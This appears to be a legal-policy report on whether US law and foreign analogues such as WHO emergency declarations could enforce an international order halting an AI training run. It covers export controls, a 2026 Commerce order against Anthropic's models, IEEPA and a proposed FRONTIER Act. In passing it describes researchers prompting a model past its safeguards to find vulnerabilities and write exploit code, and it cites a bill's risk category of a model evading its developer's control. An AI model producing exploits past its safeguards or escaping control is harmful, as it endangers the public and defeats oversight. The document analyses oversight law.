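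US controls have moved from shipments towards access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export in an order to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this treatment novel. The rule of 19 November applies to advanced chips for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

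BIS may have exceeded its powers in issuing this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access. A data centre that challenged the rule would cite both facts.

The limit is also too high to enforce a halt. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's peak computing power, and about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. On the figures Scher and colleagues use, that many chips could exceed their 10^24 ceiling in about 15 days.

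### A training run that never crosses a border

None of these controls would stop the company in the hypothetical, which trains its own model on its own computers in the United States and sends nothing abroad. However, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American laboratory also counts as an export. If BIS listed the technology behind the model on day 40, many of the company's foreign researchers would need licences to keep working on it. BIS might exempt them, as it exempted foreign employees who already had access when it issued the 2024 rule. Even without an exemption, the company's American staff could finish the training run.

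Congress could close this gap by requiring a licence for listed training runs as well as for exports. As with the drug statute, it would need to give the agency a deadline in hours, or the agency could delay as BIS did over intrusion software.

A government that had made only a political commitment could still decline to pass such a law. Its partners could then follow BIS's 2024 example and reserve easier access to chips and chipmaking equipment for countries that enforce findings. This would put pressure on countries that import chips, including even the United States, which relies on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for the most advanced ones. But a company that already has its chips could finish the remaining fifty days of training before any shortage affected it.

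## WHO public health emergency declarations in national law

The International Health Regulations, unlike the Wassenaar lists, are a treaty, and nearly every country is a party. They let one official, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The declaration doesn't oblige any government to close a border or detain anyone, but several governments have written it into their own laws, where it helps to trigger powers over private persons.

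### How the Director-General decides

WHO's member states adopted the current International Health Regulations at the World Health Assembly in 2005. The Regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time, and they took effect in the United States on 18 July 2007, according to CDC's *International Health Regulations*. They define an international emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

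A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify WHO. The Director-General consults that government, normally takes advice from a committee of outside experts, and decides alone whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although nine of the fifteen committee members opposed it. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola before the committee had met, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*.

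No government can vote on the declaration or veto it, whereas each member of the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could block a pause order. Governments probably accept the Director-General alone having this much power because the declaration has few direct effects. He issues temporary recommendations with it, on matters such as screening travellers. These lapse after three months unless he extends them, and the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A government that goes further, for instance by refusing entry to travellers, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The drafters of an AI treaty may face the same trade-off, because governments will be less willing to be bound by a finding that is easier to make.

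### The American quarantine rule

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can detain people travelling between states who have caught a listed disease but cannot yet pass it on. It may do so only if the disease "would be likely to cause a public health emergency" if it spread. In CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), the agency defined such an emergency for the first time, in section 70.1 of its regulations (42 CFR 70.1). Any one of five events is enough. Two are determinations by US officials, the CDC's director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The other three depend on WHO:

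- a government notifies WHO of an outbreak as a possible international emergency;
- the Director-General declares an international emergency;
- the Director-General issues recommendations about the outbreak.

Some commenters on the proposed rule objected that it gave up US sovereignty. One asked whether a WHO declaration would still count if the President or the Secretary disagreed with it. CDC replied that this was unlikely to happen, that it remained under the authority of both, and that it would "continue to make its own independent decisions". CDC would decide for itself whether to quarantine anyone, but its reply did not directly answer the question. Under the text of the rule, a WHO declaration would meet the definition of a public health emergency even if the President or the Secretary disagreed with it.

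Fifteen state attorneys general raised the point again in July 2022. In a petition published by the Oklahoma Attorney General, they objected that three of the definitions "rely solely" on WHO and asked the health department to delete them. The department refused that October, according to Ballotpedia's *States sue HHS to overturn public health emergency rule* (2023), and Texas and Oklahoma sued.

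The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case in August 2023 (*Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2023). Judge Terry Means accepted that WHO could determine on its own that an emergency existed under the rule, which neither side disputed. But CDC would still have to choose to use its quarantine power before anyone could be detained, and the government had never relied on the WHO definitions alone. He therefore held that the states had no concrete injury and could not sue. He did not decide whether the definitions were lawful.

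His ruling left them in force, and they appear to remain in place. GAO's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026) reviewed a 2026 rule that amends the separate regulations on arrivals from abroad.

A WHO declaration thus makes a power available in US law without requiring anyone to use it. The disease must also be on a list that the President sets by executive order, and CDC pointed out in 2017 that the list did not include Zika, over which WHO had declared an emergency. An AI statute built this way would let an official halt the training run on day 40, but would also let him do nothing until day 90.

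The procedure for a detained person is more worth copying. CDC must reassess a quarantine order within 72 hours of serving it, while the order stays in force. The person can then request a medical review, with witnesses and a representative, and the government pays for the representative if the person is poor. The official who signed the order cannot conduct the review, though a colleague can. Breaking quarantine can bring a fine and up to a year in jail. On the same timetable, if the agency halted training on day 40, it would have to reassess the halt by day 43. A developer would surely object to a reviewer from the same agency, but Congress could easily require an outside one.

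### 30 January 2020

WHO declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert committee had failed to agree on whether it should. It advised against restrictions on travel and trade.

In the United States, the declaration satisfied the definition in section 70.1 that day, and nothing else changed automatically. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a domestic emergency on 31 January and backdated it to 27 January. The President used his power over immigration to bar entry, from 2 February, to most foreigners who had recently been in China. CDC quarantined people returning from Wuhan. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the government eventually held about 1,000 people from Wuhan and the cruise ship Diamond Princess for fourteen days, and another 2,000 from a second ship.

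Italy's health minister stopped flights from China on 30 January 2020 under his own powers, after two Chinese tourists in Rome tested positive. The next day the cabinet declared a six-month state of emergency, citing WHO's declaration among its reasons. The state of emergency let the head of the civil protection service issue orders that departed from ordinary law. The first lockdowns of Italian towns came only with a decree-law on 23 February, 24 days after WHO's declaration.

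Japan's cabinet had already decided on 28 January to classify the disease as one for which the authorities could compel patients to enter hospital. The order was due to take effect on 7 February, but after WHO's declaration the government brought the date forward to 1 February. From that day it also refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in Hubei, the province around Wuhan.

All three governments had the means to act within two days, which would be day 42 of the training run, but none was required to. The declaration gave Italy a reason to act and encouraged Japan to, but the powers came from domestic law, and all three governments immediately went against WHO's advice on travel. An AI finding with no more legal force would help an official who already wanted to halt a run and had a statute that allowed it, but it would not compel an official who preferred to let the run finish.

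The United States decided for itself when its emergency measures would end, as it had when they began. In February 2020, US officials made a rule on collecting airline passenger data that was to expire two incubation periods after the last known case, or earlier if the Secretary found it unnecessary (CDC, 2025). WHO's view that the emergency was over would not have ended the rule. WHO lifted its declaration on 5 May 2023, and the US emergency ran until 11 May.

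### Swiss, German and EU law

Under Switzerland's Epidemics Act, a "special situation" exists if WHO has found an international emergency and the emergency also threatens public health in Switzerland. After consulting the cantons, the federal government may then take measures that are normally left to them, such as banning events or closing schools. It first used this power against the coronavirus on 28 February 2020, 29 days after WHO's declaration, when it banned gatherings of more than 1,000 people.

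Germany adopted a similar test in November 2020. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can find an "epidemic situation of national significance" if WHO has declared an emergency and a dangerous disease threatens to enter the country. It can also do so without a WHO declaration if the disease is spreading or about to spread across several German states.

Both countries let WHO decide whether a global emergency exists, but decide for themselves whether it endangers their own population. This makes sense for a disease, which may be serious in Congo and no threat in Switzerland. It would suit AI less well, because the draft treaties assume that a dangerous model endangers every country, wherever it is trained. A separate national test would mostly give the host government a respectable reason to refuse to enforce the international finding.

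The EU once gave WHO's emergency declarations priority over its own but has since moved away from that approach. Under a 2013 decision, the European Commission could recognise a health emergency only if WHO had not yet declared one. Recognition by either body allowed medicines to be approved faster, on less complete data than usual. WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020 therefore had an immediate legal effect on drug companies across the EU, though it favoured them.

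Regulation 2022/2371, adopted after the pandemic, lets the Commission recognise a public health emergency at EU level. The Commission liaises with WHO first but does not need its agreement. It also considers expert advice, for instance from the EU's disease control agency, and can act immediately in urgent cases. The Council of the EU can then activate further measures, which may require manufacturers to report their production capacity and stocks of medical supplies.

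An EU regulation on AI could likewise let the Commission make its own finding that training must stop, so that a slow international body would not delay a halt in Europe. But the Commission could also decline to make a finding, so the regulation would need to say that an international finding is enough to trigger the halt and that the Commission's own finding is an additional trigger.

### The American rejection

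In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the Regulations by consensus and added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one if an international emergency involves a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The emergency must also require a faster and broader international response.

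Governments are taken to accept amendments to the International Health Regulations unless they reject them by a deadline. For the 2024 amendments, most governments had until 19 July 2025, and a few had until 19 March 2026. WHO (2024) warned that a later rejection would "have no effect". The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. According to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the amendments would have let WHO order "global lockdowns" and would have become binding whether or not the United States left the organisation.

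The claim about lockdowns is wrong, because temporary recommendations are still advice under the amended text that WHO (2024) sent to governments in July 2024. The complaint about silence has more merit. If an AI treaty let its members lower the capability trigger in the same way, the United States could take on a stricter duty by failing to object in time. This would keep the treaty current, but a US statute that followed the trigger automatically would also become stricter without a vote in Congress.

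President Trump also gave a year's notice of withdrawal from WHO in January 2025. The year has passed, but it is unclear whether the United States has left. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) explains that WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it had paid what it owed for that fiscal year. In May 2026 it still owed about $260 million. WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal, and diplomats thought it better to leave the matter vague.

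### Ebola in May 2026

On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency (WAM, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency*, 2026). Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases. WHO advised against closing borders because travellers might switch to unmonitored crossings (Business Today, *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda*, 2026).

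The next day CDC suspended the entry of foreigners who in the previous 21 days had been in either country or in South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases. On 22 May the government extended the ban to US permanent residents, whom the regulations had exempted until then. In the Federal Register's *Notice of an Amended Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2026), US health officials based the ban on their determination that the disease posed a "serious danger" of entering the country, and did not cite WHO's declaration.

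CDC's order is a good model for acting quickly. Officials issued it without a prior hearing and invited comments for thirty days while it was in force. They wrote that they needed at least thirty days for a full assessment, and they had renewed the suspension five times by 11 October, according to CDC's *Order* (2026). An AI agency with such a power could halt the run on day 41 and finish its own tests by day 71. But the international declaration contributed little, because CDC had the power before WHO acted and used it in a way that WHO opposed.

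### When the state has left the body

The Ebola declaration also raised the question of whether a WHO determination still counts under US law if the United States is not a member, though CDC did not have to answer it. Section 70.1 counts an outbreak as an emergency if the Director-General determines that it is one, and does not require the United States to belong to WHO. Ebola has been on the President's quarantine list since 2003. On a plain reading, then, Tedros's determination on 17 May 2026 met a definition in US law, sixteen months after the President had announced that the country was leaving WHO. A legislature can adopt the output of a body to which its country does not belong, as Israel does with the Wassenaar list.

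A detained traveller might reply that the rule refers to determinations under Article 12 of the Regulations, and that the United States rejected the current version of that article. This argument is weak because both the old and new versions let the Director-General declare an international emergency. A developer would have a much stronger argument if the other parties to an AI treaty had lowered the threshold for a finding over American objections, and the finding relied on the lower threshold. The statute should therefore specify which version of the threshold applies.

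The drug statute's shortcut, by contrast, applies only "if control is required by United States obligations", so it could not cover new listings if the United States left the 1961 convention. Existing orders would presumably remain in force until the Drug Enforcement Administration changed them.

With that wording in an AI statute, a President who wanted to protect a developer could try to end the duty by withdrawing from the treaty. Whether this worked in time would depend on the notice period. With a year's notice, like WHO's, withdrawal would come too late to help a company with fifty days of training left. The protocol in Medellín's case had no withdrawal clause, and President Bush withdrew the United States from it by letter. If a statute applied only "while the United States is a party", a judge might have to decide on day 40 whether a withdrawal with unpaid dues was valid.

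Wording like that of section 70.1 avoids this problem, because the duty would continue until Congress repealed it. But US companies would then be subject to findings by a body in which their government no longer had evaluators or a vote, which would make the objection that the attorneys general raised in 2022 harder to dismiss. Congress could reasonably treat halts already in force when the United States leaves differently from findings made afterward. Existing halts should continue until the agency finds that the model is safe, because otherwise a President could free a particular company by withdrawing. Later findings should bind companies only if a US agency confirms them within a few days, with training suspended in the meantime.

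## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic and other existing US powers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide the same day. No international body had made a finding about the models, and Congress had not expressly authorised anyone to stop an AI model. Commerce relied on export-control law, which it had until then applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. If the United States ratified an AI treaty without passing an implementing act, an official on day 40 would have only this power and a few others like it to rely on.

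### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

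The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

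Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text in News Times (2026). That term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Two law firms' accounts, HSF Kramer's and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), put the time to comply at about 90 minutes. Anthropic mentions no deadline, only that the order took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so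 it cut off all of them.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power to test them. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment"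 with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

A halt on these terms would begin on day 40 and end on day 58, after which the developer could finish its training run. Lutnick could lift the order without anyone's consent, and he did so after Anthropic made promises to the US government. Other parties to an AI treaty would want a say before a halt ended that way.

### Letters to a single company

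Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export even though no published rule requires one. The duty begins at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about named customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

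A single department can impose or lift a restriction by "is informed" letter on its own judgment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but need not sign off on such letters, and that no interagency review preceded this one, according to S&P Global (2026). This makes the letter faster than anything else the government could use against a developer.

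The order applied inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but in these regulations the phrase means a transfer within a foreign country. Neither rule restricts what an American company gives to American citizens.

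### Whether an answer from a model is an export

Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt to a server and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the server. Most of the order is lawful only if that exchange counts as exporting the model, and BIS had long advised otherwise. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS did not treat remote access to software as an export unless the user also received technology or source code, as Mayer Brown points out. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology does not release it, because the user has not learned anything about the technology. And in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

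Commerce could answer that access is enough to copy a model. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This analogy works only for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. For them it is hard to rebut, because they receive even less of Fable than a buyer of ordinary software receives of the program.

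Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer could be controlled technology if it explained how to build a cyberweapon. Because the user clearly receives the answer, this argument avoids the difficulty about release. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build. To defend a total ban with this argument, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute.

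Both legal grounds Lutnick cited have problems of their own. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That risk is an odd reason to cut off programmers in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worry about those services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

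The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies such a technology. They also asked what would make him lift the order and whether other companies' models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review does not answer their first question, because this section requires the process for identifying a technology, not for issuing a letter.

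The regulations exempt published software, but this exemption helps Anthropic less than the millions of people who had used Fable might suggest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that software counts as published if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic never gave its users a copy of Fable to pass on.

Kessler defended the order to the committee, saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The critics have the better legal argument about remote access, although the government may well have had good reason to act, and to act quickly. The government's position would be much stronger if it had restricted only the weights,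 which are the technology itself, but such an order would have affected almost none of Fable's users.

### Legion's lawsuit

No judge decided any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington after its software developers in Canada lost access to Fable. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension cannot catch up afterwards. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory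 powers. The argument about statutory powers was one of the few available to Legion under export law.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order. Legion might have been able to keep the case alive, as the airlines did after the DC-10 ban ended, because on 26 June Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed. But Legion had access to the model again, and a precedent would mostly have helped others.

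Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to challenge an order in court if it can get the order lifted by negotiating. If the order were to stop training, there might be no one else who could sue, because customers have no contract for a model still in training.

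Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which in February had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin held that the label was illegal and found that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. The government is expected to fight the ruling. A developer ordered to stop training could also claim retaliation, which some commentators suspected in June, when Commerce left models with comparable abilities alone. An international finding would help the government answer that claim, because it would give a reason for choosing the developer that did not come from the officials the developer had offended.

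### IEEPA

Unlike export law, IEEPA, the emergency law behind most US sanctions, does not require the government to show that anything was exported. The Treasury already uses it to prohibit supplying certain cloud services to Russia. The President could probably use it in the same way to forbid a developer from serving named foreign companies or countries.

Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers IEEPA a weaker basis than export law for the June order. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" such as books, films and news, and there is at least a fair argument that the exemption covers a model that answers in text. Legion made this argument in its complaint. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Existing emergency orders fit poorly too, because even the most relevant one, on information and communications technology, was meant for risky imports.

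IEEPA has two further weaknesses against a training run in Texas. First, the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The government could point to foreign spies who might steal the weights, but the international body's finding would concern the model's own capabilities. Second, there must be a foreign interest in the property. If the developer rented its data centre from a foreign owner, the President could try to prohibit its use, because IEEPA expressly covers the use of property, but in the hypothetical an American company owns the computers.

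In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. IEEPA does let the President prohibit transactions, so a ban is closer to the statute's text than a tariff is. But the Court's narrow reading would still make it harder to persuade judges that a law about foreign threats and foreign property covers an American company's research at home.

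### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic industry, which IEEPA mostly does not. Under Title I, the President can require companies to prioritize government contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Congress has widened the definition of national defense several times, and official guidance covers preparation for cyberattacks and pandemics. A 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so the President could use the Act on day 40 only if Congress had extended it since.

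The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use these powers against a training run. The government could allocate chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or it could order a developer that did not meet them to give priority to other work. On day 40 an official might, for example, place a top-priority order for a large defence simulation to run on the computers training the model, and the training would have to wait until the simulation was done.

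This would be a very unusual use of a law meant to get goods produced. During the Covid-19 pandemic the government used priority orders to obtain masks and ventilators, and no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. A court might well question whether the simulation was needed. The developer could also rent other computers and continue training from its latest checkpoint, unless the government had allocated those as well.

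The Defense Production Act is more useful before a finding than after one. Section 705 lets the President collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training of large models and the results of their safety tests, and the Commerce Department was requiring reports by January 2024. An agency with current reports would know which data centre to contact on day 40. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and use them as a defence against antitrust claims. Rival developers could agree to pause when an international body made a finding, without the risk that a court would treat the pause as a cartel. But a developer that disputed the finding could refuse to sign.

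### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that the government can examine the model's cyber capabilities. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting.

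An official therefore could not cite it as authority for a halt. Even without the disclaimer, the President would need some other source of power to halt training. Commerce avoided the disclaimer by requiring a licence under export law. Kessler then told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. Such pressure can delay a release, but the system starts when a developer is ready to share a model, and by then the training that an international finding was meant to stop may be over.

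### The powers available on day 40

Export control is the best existing power for cutting off foreign access. On day 40, BIS could write to the developer and require a licence before any foreign national saw the weights of the partly trained model. That order would have a stronger legal basis than the June order because staff who handle weights do receive the technology. But like a listing of the technology, it would leave American staff free to finish the training run.

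The June order stopped all use of Fable only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. HSF Kramer reports that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that information, a company could obey the next such order and keep serving Americans. A training run has no users, and a developer already knows its employees' nationalities, so it could comply with a similar order by excluding foreign employees and continue training.

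BIS can stop American chips from reaching a foreign data centre, by published rule or by letter, and has done so for years, but it cannot use export law to withhold them from an American developer in Texas. The government might be able to do that only through the Defense Production Act's allocation power, and the developer in the hypothetical already has the chips it needs.

None of these powers gives the government a secure legal basis for stopping the training run itself. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar view before the June order, concluding that existing powers could not support a full system for licensing the creation and release of advanced models. The powers also don't oblige anyone to act on an international finding, so an official who decided not to send a letter would break no US law.

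Lutnick could still pressure the developer to stop training its new model by threatening to restrict foreign sales of its existing ones. Anthropic gave up its two best products within hours of receiving a letter of doubtful legality, and a company with many foreign customers might abandon a training run almost as quickly. But the threat would use export law to control training, which is not an export, and it would be much less effective against a developer that sold little abroad or was willing to sue.

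## Proposed and enacted laws that let a regulator suspend an AI model

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the order against Anthropic, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would let the Commerce Secretary stop a training run. Most of the bill concerns transparency and would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors. Section 8 adds emergency orders.

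### What the Secretary must find

Under section 8 the Secretary "may" suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must play one of three parts in the incident:

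- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the harm may be months away. That reading would help the Secretary act against a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that the risk exists.

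After a finding that a model has crossed a capability trigger, the Secretary would still have to explain how that capability could lead to one of the three kinds of incident.

The developer in the hypothetical could also argue that its model is not yet a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and on day 40 the developer's model is less than half trained. At a steady computing speed, it will have passed 10^26 operations by then only if the full run will use at least 2.25 × 10^26. The government could answer that the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, and that a power over "development" would achieve little if it began only late in the run. The government probably has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained" to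 the definition of a frontier model.

The threshold is also a hundred times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft's pause orders apply to runs below the ceiling, so officials could not use section 8 to enforce any of them. They also could not lower the threshold by regulation, because the bill only lets them raise it.

### The hypothetical under section 8

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before completing the written finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too imminent. The developer then has a limited time to request a hearing.

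| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 40 | The international body makes its finding |
| 41 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and training stops |
| 44 | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress |
| 51 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 81 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 86 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
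| 171 | A final order issued on day 81 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The order could take effect as quickly as the British sanctions listing, but it ends unless the Secretary keeps acting. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts. If he lets it lapse on day 86, the developer can resume training and complete the remaining 49 days by day 135. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk is no longer imminent, even if the international finding still stands.

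The Secretary or an officer he chooses conducts the hearing. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer everything he relied on. If he relied on the international finding, he would need the test results behind it, so the treaty should require the international body to hand them over.

Section 8 limits court review to reduce the risk that a court will suspend the halt until it no longer matters. Courts may review a provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless that court decides otherwise.

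An order also binds anyone, such as a cloud provider, who knows of it and helps the developer break it. It covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its weights or outputs. The developer could still train a new model from scratch with the same code and data until the Secretary added that training run to the order.

The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day. Over the remaining 49 days, that could total $490 million, roughly the cost of a large training run. Wilful violations can also be punished by up to 10 years in prison.

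### Private verifiers and the 72-hour referral

The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the verifier decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order".

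An international finding could enter US law by this route. The verifier must report within seven days if it determines, in light of new information, that its earlier favourable assessment no longer holds. An international finding would surely count as new information, but the verifier decides for itself what the finding proves. If it agreed with the international body on day 40, its referral would be due by day 43.

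The Secretary could then choose not to act, because Section 8 names no international body, sets no deadline for answering a referral and gives nobody the right to demand an order. Courts are also unlikely to force the Secretary to issue one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A finding would thus be useful evidence for a Secretary who wanted to act, but ignoring it would break no US law.

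### The exclusive means of a halt

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it "expressly refers to this section". A developer could ignore an order made under a law without that reference and sue to have the order declared invalid.

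If this had been law in June 2026, Commerce could not have openly used export controls against Fable on safety grounds. Officials might have cited espionage instead, but the clause covers any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. This is the bill's main appeal to companies, because it replaces a private letter of doubtful legality with hearings and deadlines.

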